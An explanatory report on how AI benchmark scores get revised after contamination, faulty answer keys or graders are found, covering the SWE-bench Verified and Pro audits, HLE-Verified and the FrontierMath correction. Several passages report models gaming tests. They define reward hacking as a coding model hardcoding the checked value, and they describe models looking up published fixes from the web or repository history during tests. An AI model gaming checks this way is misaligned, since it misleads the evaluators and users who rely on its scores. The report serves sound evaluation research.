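# Revising AI evaluation results after contamination or errors are found

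## What is a revised evaluation result, and what causes revisions?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the responses. The result is usually one number, the share of items that the model passes. Developers now report these scores when they release models, and forecasters and regulators read them as measures of progress or danger. Scores can also influence research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how a strong result on the image benchmark ImageNet helped start the turn to deep learning in 2012.

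A revised evaluation result is a score that changed after publication. One cause is errors in the test questions. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones in FrontierMath, the research organization's set of very hard mathematics problems. Other causes are questions leaking into training data, test software that limits models' performance, and changes in evaluators' methods.

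### From a test item to a published number

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks, produces a score. Each task starts from a resolved bug report in an open-source Python project. The model gets the text of the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code. A grader runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. The model passes a task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of the 500 tasks it passes. The best published score was 80.9% as of February 2026.

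A test item can be flawed before any model attempts it. One item comes from a code change that fixed three bugs. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fix the bug they were asked to fix and still fail. Another problem is contamination, which occurs when a model is exposed in training to the questions or answers of a test it later takes. It is hard to avoid here because the bug reports and their fixes are public. OpenAI probed three models from three companies, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

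A model's response also depends on the harness, the software around the model that sets its prompts, tools, memory and limits on time or tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). A poor harness leaves an elicitation gap, the difference between what the test drew out of the model and what a better setup would draw out. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025, after models had been hitting the limit increasingly often. Some failures have little to do with the model. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 hardest problems. The evaluation's rules generally counted such errors as wrong answers, and the published score was 2%.

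Revisions can also result from errors in the answer key, meaning the stored correct answers, or in the grader, which is the code, model or person that decides whether a response passes. In one SWE-bench item, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. Graders that read prose can also make mistakes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer for multiple-choice questions whose prompt requested a final line stating the answer. The scorer ignored that line and took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response, so a model that gave the right letter and then explained why the other options were wrong could fail. On one probe, this error gave a model with extra training a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points, and the researchers withdrew the result.

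Whoever averages the results has to decide whether a crashed run counts as a failure or is left out of the denominator. Any faults that remain at publication then spread. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), benchmark makers freeze their answer labels at release, and later benchmarks copy those labels, including the errors. An error in one answer key may therefore require revising results on several benchmarks.

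### Revision, correction, provisional result, vintage

Statistical offices routinely publish early figures for the economy and replace them as fuller data arrive, so they have a settled vocabulary for changing numbers. Carson, Khawaja and Morrison (2003), in *Revisions Policy for Official Statistics*, define a revision as any change in a value that an official agency has released. Of the eight reasons they list for revisions, three concern better source data, two concern routine recalculation, two concern improved methods or concepts, and the last is the correction of errors.

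*Corrections and revisions policy for official statistics*, an English policy updated in December 2025, uses "revision" for planned updates and "correction" for unplanned repairs of errors. This report uses "revision" more broadly, for any later change to a published result, whatever its cause, and "correction" for a revision that repairs a mistake. The broader sense works better for AI evaluation because a single release may fix an answer key, raise a token limit and add new items.

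A result is provisional if its publisher expects it to change, labels it as provisional and gives the reason. DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, uses the word for statistics that it will revise on a scheduled date. Any score could be wrong, so that possibility alone does not make a result provisional.

A vintage is the full set of results as they stood at one date. The term comes from economic statistics, and the United Nations' *Communicating and Disseminating Macroeconomic Statistics*, a draft chapter of the international accounting standards, defines it similarly. The size of a revision is the difference between a figure's values in two vintages. Evans (2021), in *A Taxonomy for Communicating Economic Statistics Releases, Products and Product Updates*, gives the example of a growth estimate that goes from 0.5% to 0.4%, a revision of 0.1 percentage points.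 On a leaderboard, someone who compares a new model's June score with an old model's March score may mistake a change in the test for progress in AI.

### Revisions are different from sampling error

Suppose a model passes 120 of 200 items, a score of 60%. A second run of the same test would probably give a slightly different number, even if every question and every key were perfect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of this spread. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise arises because the test contains one particular set of questions out of many that would have served equally well. For pass-or-fail items the usual standard error, which covers both, is

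√(p(1 − p)/N),

where p is the share passed and N the number of items. With p = 0.6 and N = 200 that comes to about 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 53% to 67%.

That interval describes only chance variation in a sound test. It does not account for an answer key that marks a right answer wrong, because that error recurs on every run. Increasing the test to 2,000 items shrinks the interval to about two points on each side, but if the same proportion of keys is wrong, the score is off by as much as before. A correction smaller than the margin of error can therefore still be real, because the evaluator has found specific verdicts that were wrong and changed them.

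Graders can be inconsistent as well as wrong, which makes this distinction slightly less clear. Many evaluators now use an AI model to judge written answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that such judges reversed 13.6% of their verdicts on average when they judged again with the usual randomness switched on. On a 100-question test, 13 or 14 outcomes might therefore change even though the model under test hasn't. Collecting several verdicts on each answer reduces this noise but doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

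### Which way each fault moves a score

| Cause | Usual effect on the score | What a repair takes |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Up | New items, or an estimate of what the model would have passed unaided |
| Reward hacking | Up | A stricter check, and often a reading of the responses |
| Key or grader rejects right answers | Down | Re-grading: scoring the stored responses again |
| Key or grader accepts wrong answers | Up | Re-grading |
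| Unclear or misstated question | Down | A new wording and re-running: collecting new responses |
| Weak harness | Down | Re-running with a better setup |
| Change of method | Either | An estimate of how old and new scores correspond |

Reward hacking means passing a check without doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a function that returns the expected value for the one input under test but fails on every other input. Unlike contamination, which depends on what a model has seen before the test, reward hacking happens during the test, so it can occur even on unpublished items. OpenAI notes that good tests should ignore unimportant details of a solution and also resist shortcuts. These aims conflict because an evaluator who loosens a test to accept more valid fixes may also accept some fake ones.

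A similar but milder problem in multiple-choice tests is that models can answer some items from the options alone, for example because one option is the odd one out. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) looked for such items. A correct answer reached this way is not always suspect, since the model may have inferred the question from the options. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could solve 83% of the items without the question. After the researchers set aside the cases where the models had inferred the real question, 6% remained.

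The same audit provides evidence on two of the directions in the table, using ten models and twelve benchmarks. The evidence that badly written items lower scores is consistent. Models averaged 75% on items that broke two or more rules of good question writing and 83% on the rest, and they scored lower on the flawed items in all eleven benchmarks that allowed the comparison. The evidence that contamination raises scores is weaker. Averaged across benchmarks, models scored 78% on items that the researchers found online and 76% on the others. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the gap was 85% to 75%, but in eight of the twelve benchmarks the online items had slightly lower scores. This is probably due in part to the measure, since a question on a web page may never have entered a model's training data, and exam questions that people post as study aids may differ in difficulty from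 the rest. There is little doubt about how leaked answers raise scores, but the size of the effect has to be established case by case.

The usual direction of a revision can also reverse. A wrong answer key normally lowers a capable model's score, but it raises the score of a model that has learned the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* tested reward models, which developers train to rate other models' responses, and found one that agreed with the mistaken labels 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. Contamination or heavy tuning toward the benchmark would explain that. Changes of method have no usual direction. When METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI models can complete, re-estimates these "time horizons" on a new set of tasks, some models' estimates can rise while others fall.

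### A worked example

The model in the earlier example passed 120 of 200 items. A review then finds 20 items on which correct answers were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. The model had failed all 20, but its stored responses show that it answered 15 of them correctly. Re-grading raises its score to 135 of 200, or 67.5%.

The review also finds ten leaked items among the other 180. The model passed all ten, but the evaluator estimates that it would have passed only five without the leak. Subtracting the other five passes leaves 130 of 200, or 65%. Twenty verdicts have changed, fifteen from fail to pass and five from pass to fail, and the score has risen five points. If the leak had accounted for fifteen passes instead of five, thirty verdicts would have changed and the score would have returned to its original 60%, so a stable score is poor evidence that a test is sound.

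*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) relabeled images from a benchmark built from pictures that models tend to get wrong. Under the corrected labels, the best of 103 models passed 26% of the images it had previously failed and failed 13% of those it had previously passed, where the old labels named things that weren't in the picture. Its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, although more than one in six of its results changed. On a somewhat different selection of the images, the researchers also tried accepting either the old or the new labels. This raised the same model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, because accepting additional labels can only add passes. Evaluators who look for wrongly rejected answers but not wrongly accepted ones will likewise inflate the corrected score.

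The arithmetic above also assumes that the two faults affect different items, but both can affect the same one. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench tasks that reviewers judged almost impossible because the tests required details missing from the description. On one of these tasks, the model's written reasoning drew on knowledge of the project's later release notes, including the parameter that the tests required. Contamination had allowed the model to pass a faulty grader. In such a case, an evaluator cannot calculate the two adjustments separately and add them.

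The evaluator could also drop the thirty faulty items instead of repairing them. The model passed 110 of the remaining 170, which gives 64.7%. This is close to the repaired score of 65%, but only by coincidence. If the model had been right on only five of the twenty wrongly keyed items, the repaired score would have been 60%, and the score after dropping would still have been 64.7%.

Repairing faulty items gives an estimate of how the model does on the test as its makers intended it, while dropping them measures how it does on a smaller test. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, measured on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Dropping items changes the fixed set, but does little harm to an estimate of generalized accuracy if the faulty items are a fair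 sample of the whole. Often they are not, probably because people writing the answer key make more mistakes on hard questions. Balepur and colleagues compared the rankings of ten models before and after removing items with two or more writing errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. The rankings changed more than they did when the same number of items was removed at random.

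Dropping a faulty question takes less work than repairing it, and is sometimes the only option, as when nobody can say what the right answer is. Repairs can also introduce new errors. MMLU-Pro, a harder reworking of MMLU, added wrong options written by an AI model, and Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with a supposedly wrong option that is in fact correct rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but one of the new wrong options is "does not change", which means the same thing.

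## What can be done with a score once contamination is found?

An evaluator who finds a wrong answer key can usually rescore the stored responses. Contamination is harder to correct, because the stored responses don't show how the model would have answered without the leak. The evaluator has to establish that the model saw the item and how much the exposure raised its score. Researchers often have good evidence of exposure but much less evidence of its effect, and they rarely have an estimate precise enough to subtract from a published score.

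### How evaluators detect contamination

The most direct way to detect contamination is to check whether a model can recite test material. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes this in base models, which have had only the first stage of training and continue whatever text they receive. After answering one programming problem, a model wrote out the next four problems in the same test, in order and with their solutions, and reproduced a typo, "examble". Chance can't plausibly explain a match like this, but a match on a two-line bug fix is weaker evidence because there may be only one sensible way to write it.

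A model may have seen a test even if it recites none of it. It may have memorized an answer but not the wording, and *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) notes that later training with reinforcement learning can hide the traces. For coding tests, evaluators can also compare a model's passing solutions with the original fixes, as *SWE Atlas* (2026) did. It found too little similarity to suggest memorization, but acknowledged that this doesn't rule it out.

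Developers can search their own training data for passages that match test questions. Outsiders rarely have that data, and the search misses paraphrases. The result can also depend on the minimum match length, which is fairly arbitrary. *HRM-Text* (2026) includes such a search for a small language model. On the reading test DROP, contamination had a statistically significant effect when the minimum was 13 consecutive tokens, but not when it was 20.

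Another method compares results on public items with results on private, newer or reworded ones. A gap suggests that exposure helped, as long as the two sets are equally hard, which is difficult to ensure. Xiao and Cheng first tried to compare models that could have seen a benchmark with models too old to have seen it, but for 9 of the 11 benchmarks in one dataset, no models were old enough. They then compared results on each question with results on a paraphrase of it. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending, even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, because the rewording had made the questions harder. Without a correction for this, the method would have found widespread contamination that wasn't there. It also fails to detect contamination in a model that trained on the paraphrases.

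Evaluators can also look for knowledge that the task text doesn't supply, such as GPT-5.2's use of a parameter name that the tests required but the description omitted. Such evidence ties outside knowledge to a particular solution, but it doesn't show where the knowledge came from. Django, the web framework in question, publishes its release notes, so the model could have learned the name without seeing the benchmark. As a baseline, *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for files outside it, which suggests that much of the apparent recall was guesswork or general familiarity.

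### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench Verified was itself a repair of the original SWE-bench (2023), which contained many tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three people reading each one. OpenAI dropped the 68.3% in which at least one reader found a serious problem and took the final 500 from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original to 33.2% on the new version. Part of the rise may have come from easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

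In February 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, covering 138 tasks that its o3 reasoning model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests rejected working solutions over implementation details. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other faults.

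Those percentages correspond to 49 narrow, 26 wide and 7 other tasks, for a total of 82, or 16.4% of the 500 tasks. A model that failed these 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so it was only 2.7 points, or 13 to 14 tasks, below that ceiling.

The ceiling isn't strict, because models sometimes pass faulty tasks. If the 82 faulty tasks include all 31 of the almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, a model with the same knowledge could reach 89.8%. This also makes existing scores hard to interpret. A model that scores 80.9% passes about 404 tasks. If it failed all 82 faulty tasks, it solved about 97% of the rest, but if it passed 31 of the faulty ones, it solved only about 89% of the rest.

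The 59.4% doesn't carry over to the 362 unaudited tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 that a strong model kept failing, and a faulty test is one reason for failing. Extending the rate to all 500 tasks would give 297 faulty ones and a ceiling near 41%, about half of what models had already scored. Some unaudited tasks may also be faulty. Since o3 passed them consistently, their tests must accept some solutions, but they may accept wrong ones too, or o3 may have remembered a requirement the task didn't state. The 16.4% is therefore a minimum for the whole set, and it is already well above the 5–10% error rate estimated earlier in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

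OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination on every task. GPT-5 was given the task description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to vary its approach. One judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. Another checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much in the strongest cases. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, given only a task's ID, produced exact details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. The published example for GPT-5.2 is less striking because the prompt described the problem and the fix was a two-line check. However, the model also reproduced a condition that wasn't in the prompt.

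OpenAI published examples but did not report what share of the tasks each model could recall. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured that share for a different group of models. Human experts revealed each task description piece by piece and noted when a model supplied details it had not yet received. Every model showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled the fix itself or details of the tests on more than 18%.

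OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. It did not offer corrected scores and could not have derived them from the audit, which did not measure, for each model, how many passes exposure had added or how many good solutions the faulty tests had rejected.

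### How much exposure adds to a score

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination by deliberately training a model on a test. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained one version of a small model on clean examples and another on a mixture that included six benchmarks, each repeated three times. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks and the clean one 42.5%. The effect was very uneven, with the score rising from 21.7% to 40% on one set of competition problems and staying at 77.5% on another.

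Xiao and Cheng used results from models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After the correction for difficulty, these models scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases. Models trained only on the legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of the MATH test to the training data of new models. Scores rose with the number of copies and the size of the model, most sharply at around 100 copies.

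An evaluator can't simply subtract one of these figures from a published score, because the researchers chose how often the leaked questions appeared in training, and outsiders seldom know this for a company's model. *LeakScale* (2026), another controlled experiment, has the same limit. It estimates the effect of planned exposure, not of the contamination that models pick up from the web.

For SWE-bench Verified, the experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer. Before giving the tasks to the models, they renamed files and functions, reordered code, rewrote passages near the bug and reworded the task, without changing what the program did. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The changes did not lower pass rates on tasks from after the models' release, which suggests that they hadn't just made the work harder.

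This is fairly good evidence that familiarity raises scores, but it's less clear how much of that familiarity is contamination, because a programmer who knows Django well will also fix its bugs more easily. The newer tasks may also come from projects that the models knew less well, in which case disguising them would have removed less familiarity. Even knowing exactly how much contamination raised the score would not be enough to correct the 80.9%, because the faulty tests lower it.

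### Audits of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which requires longer code changes. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) presented the benchmark as resistant to contamination. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% of its tasks, compared with more than 70% of those in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's probing also found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

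OpenAI retracted the recommendation about five months later, in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents then reviewed the flagged tasks more closely and classed 200 (27.4% of the full set) as broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%, which applies to the whole set because the filter had covered every task. Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, also found wrong verdicts in roughly a third of the runs it reviewed, according to VentureBeat.

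Top scores had meanwhile climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If models failed every broken task, the highest possible score would be between 66% and 73%, so they must have passed some of them. Lenient tests explain part of the excess, since adding back the tasks that reviewers marked mainly for accepting incomplete work raises the maximum to roughly 75–77%. The remaining passes probably came from tasks with unstated or misleading requirements, where models guessed well, remembered the fix or found it during the test.

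Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit of 731 Claude Opus 4.8 runs at the coding-tool company Cursor. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the project's stored history. When Cursor restricted access to both sources, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

This exposure happened during the test, not in training, but it lets us compare exposure with its effect. About 400 passes involved a retrieved fix, yet the score fell by only about 100 tasks. The model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answers. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. A frontier model copied published fixes on 351 tasks that it passed, and it still passed 237 of them without access to GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The number of exposed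 passes therefore overstates how many depended on exposure, at least when a model looks up answers during the test.

Dan and colleagues also repaired the benchmark, changing 391 tasks and discarding 89, which left 642. They changed or discarded far more tasks than OpenAI had counted as broken, largely because 228 tasks mainly needed repairs to the grading setup or the software environment. To check a rewritten description, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, and kept it only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. The best model now solves 99.4% of the tasks.

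The new version stops models from looking up fixes during the test, but it can't remove what they memorized in training, and all the fixes are older than the models. Some tests are also still too lenient. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the repaired version accepted a wrong fix. The 99.4% may therefore include some passes from memorized or wrong fixes.

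### Remedies and what they do to old scores

Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 items, and a search for contamination then flags 100 items as exposed. The model passed 95 of the flagged items and 305 of the other 400. The evaluator has several options.

| Remedy | Result in the example | Old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the exposed items | 76.3% of 400 items | Recomputed, if item-level results survive |
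| Report the subsets separately | 76.3% clean, 95% exposed | Kept, with the split beside them |
| Count exposed items as failures | 61% of 500 items | Recomputed on the same number of items |
| Replace the test | A new score on new items | Kept as a separate, closed series |
| Retire the test | No new score | Kept as a record, with a warning |

According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened three SWE-bench tests for signs of memorization and left the flagged tasks out of its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. But different models have been exposed to different items, so if each developer removes only the items its own model has memorized, every model ends up with a different test. Removing every item that any model has memorized keeps the comparison fair, but it can leave very few items. On SWE-bench Verified, Chen and colleagues found exposure on more than 65% of tasks for every model, so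 fewer than 175 of the 500 tasks would remain.

Evaluators can keep all the results by reporting separate scores for questions that overlap with the training data and questions that don't. For example, *HRM-Text* reports 81.1% on 5,904 DROP questions that showed no overlap, about 19 points below its score on the exposed questions. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because the exposed questions could have been easier. A comparison with models that never saw those questions, if such models exist, would help to separate the two explanations.

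*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calculates its "Anti-Hack" score by counting exposed items as failures. This keeps the size of the test fixed and gives models no credit for items they are known to have seen. It is also harsh, because it assumes the model would have failed all of them. If the model could have solved two-thirds of its 95 exposed passes unaided, about the proportion that Dan and colleagues found when they blocked GitHub, its score would be 73.7% instead of 61%. The proportion may be quite different for memorized answers. Detection errors also affect the score, because exposed passes that the search misses still count as genuine.

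Evaluators can replace a contaminated test instead of repairing its items. Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 programming tasks that, according to Epoch AI, its makers wrote from scratch and never submitted to the public projects. Models work on them without internet access. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has replaced the SWE-bench Pro component of its coding index with DeepSWE, according to AI Engineer (2026). Evaluators can learn little about the old scores from a new test unless they run the same models on both. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies leaks by the remedy that each one defeats, points out that keeping a test set private prevents only one way of inflating scores. A model may still find useful material online during the test.

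Retiring a benchmark is the simplest remedy, but it leaves readers with the old scores and no better ones. It also depends on others retiring the benchmark too. After OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the SWE-bench website still hosted the Verified leaderboard and described its 500 tasks as suitable for reliable evaluation.

Scores from a contaminated test may still be usable for ranking models, even when their absolute values are too high. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models, including versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, on original questions and again on paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect larger shifts, since one deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The public models kept their order because they had gained similar amounts from exposure.

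That can't be assumed for newer coding models that look things up. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Jain reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 2.8 points above Claude Opus 4.6 under the standard setup. With access to the web and the project history restricted, Composer scored 4.5 points below Opus.

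## What happens to scores when the answer key or grader was wrong?

Scores usually rise, sometimes by a lot, when evaluators fix a wrong answer key or a faulty grader. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, and one model's score on the hardest group of problems roughly doubled. Some corrected scores are probably too high.

### The FrontierMath correction

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, models solved less than 2% of its problems, and early checks suggested that few of the problems were faulty. According to a history of the benchmark on systems-analysis.ru, reviewers rechecked 35 problems and found two wrong answers, or about 1 in 20. They also found six missing assumptions. If these affected six other problems and left them without a definite answer, the error rate was closer to 1 in 4.

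*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gave another early warning by pointing out that the first example problem released to the public contained a formula that made no sense. The problem's author agreed. Apparently nobody had reported the mistake before.

On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. Version 2 followed on June 12. Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 as corrected and 5 as removed. In Tier 4, the hardest group, 12 of the 50 problems needed correction and 7 were removed. In total, 147 of the 350 problems were faulty, more than the AI-assisted review had flagged. Version 1 is still online with its old scores, under a title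 that marks it as old.

GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% to about 73%. (The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75%, a difference of roughly one problem.) Epoch AI scores models only on the private problems. Tier 4 had 48 of these before the correction and 41 after, so GPT-5.5 went from about 17 passes to about 30. The corrections can't explain the whole increase. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 repaired problems before and passed all 12 afterwards, it would have reached only 29. At least one of the new passes, and probably several, came from unchanged problems. Those could be due to chance or to different settings, since the version 2 tests used maximum reasoning effort.

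Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores were higher across the board and that model rankings were similar. The old scores allow only a rough test of the statement about rankings. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists these version 1 results on Tiers 1–3:

| Model | Score on version 1, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.6% |
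| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% |

The top four are within five points of each other, and each score has a standard error of about three points. Their order was already uncertain, so a change in it would mean little. The 15-point gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro is much more likely to remain after a correction. Tier 4 has fewer than 50 problems, so its standard error is about seven points. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put GPT-5.4 Pro at 38% on version 1 of that tier, one problem ahead of GPT-5.5. The claim of "similar rankings" is therefore believable for the large gaps, but nobody can check it for the small ones.

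The old scores were also closer to the maximum than they looked. A model that failed every faulty problem in Tiers 1–3 could have scored at most about 57%, so GPT-5.5 Pro, at 52.4%, may have solved around nine in ten of the sound problems. Comparing scores across versions can also exaggerate progress. The Tier 4 record rose 50 points, from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on version 1 to Claude Fable 5's 88% on version 2, but on version 2 alone, Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 13 to 15 points.

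### From a flag to a new score

An audit usually starts by flagging questions that may be faulty, because experts can't check everything. MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) calls a full manual review of tests this size prohibitively expensive. Statistical methods can narrow the search, for instance by picking out questions that strong models fail and weaker ones pass. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, 81% of the questions flagged by such a method were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions.

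Experts then have to review the flagged questions, and sometimes they find few real errors. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) used software to look for repeated exam questions whose official answers differed from one printing to the next. It flagged 27 groups of questions, but only two were real conflicts. In 14 groups, the questions went with different pictures, which the extracted text had left out. Nine other groups were flagged only because of spacing or punctuation.

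If an error is real, the evaluator can repair the question or remove it. A repaired question should still test the same thing. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two teams of experts independently propose repairs to questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. Other experts then chose between the proposals or combined them, keeping the edits as small as possible. A question counted as beyond repair if fixing it would change what it was meant to test.

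The next step is to re-grade or re-run. Epoch AI did both in January 2026, when it corrected two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI re-graded the stored responses and found that five models had solved it. The other had an error in its problem statement, so Epoch AI re-ran that problem on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two solved it. Each new pass raised a model's score by about two points.

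Skipping the weaker models saved effort and probably made little difference to their scores, but it meant those scores could not rise. Re-running only the changed questions under the old settings isolates the effect of the repair. A complete re-run mixes that effect with fresh chance variation, and often with newer settings too, as GPT-5.5's result suggests.

The last step is to publish both the old and the corrected scores. Evaluators seldom re-run every old model, so without the old scores readers would lose the only common scale for comparing many of them. A dated note of what changed also helps, though readers won't know which models benefited unless the note lists them.

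### Two large repairs: HLE-Verified and Omni-MATH-2

Zhai and colleagues began by sorting HLE's questions. Outside experts checked each question and its answer, several AI models tried to solve it up to eight times, and internal reviewers made the decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team repaired another 1,143 and could not settle the other 689, more than a quarter of the exam. It kept those in the release and labeled each with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. This seems better than forcing a decision, because reviewers who confidently repair a question they don't fully understand could easily introduce a new error.

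Seven models gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points on the full set. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, their scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. The weaker models did better on these corrected questions than on the rest. Grok 4.1, for example, passed 43% of them but, judging from the reported gains, only about 24% of the others.

One harmless explanation for this is that a wrong key makes an easy question look hard, so easy questions with wrong keys tend to end up in hard exams. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that image benchmarks built from models' failures collect label errors in the same way. A more worrying explanation is that, because models helped check the questions and suggest edits, the repairs moved the key toward answers models tend to give. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

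One of the repairs shows how hard this can be to judge. Speculative decoding is a way to speed up a language model by having a second model draft the text, token by token, for the first to accept or reject. A question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because different calculations on the hardware give slightly different probabilities. The new answer is exactly 1, from the formula

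r = min(1, P_target / P_draft),

where the two probabilities are equal if the models are identical. That is the right answer in theory. An engineer could still defend the old answer as a description of real hardware, and perhaps that was the point of the question.

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes Omni-MATH-2, a repaired set of 4,428 competition mathematics problems. A mathematician went through all the problems twice. The team edited 647 of them, often just to fix formatting, and tagged 247 that a grader can't fairly score by comparing final answers. These included proofs, estimates and problems with missing figures. One problem asked for the perimeter of a missing figure. GPT-5 asked for the figure, and the grader marked this wrong.

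The review did not systematically check the reference answers. The main experiment examined the AI judge that compares each model's answer with the reference. Ballon and colleagues scored five models on the 4,181 untagged problems, first with Omni-Judge, the benchmark's original judge, and then with GPT-5 mini. Changing the judge put Gemini 3 Pro in first place. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but scored Kimi K2 Thinking about 4 points higher.

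Mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. When the problem and reference answer were sound, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of these disagreements, mostly because it failed to recognize the same answer written in two forms. This is strong evidence that GPT-5 mini is the better judge. The review doesn't show how often both judges made the same mistake, because it covered only disagreements.

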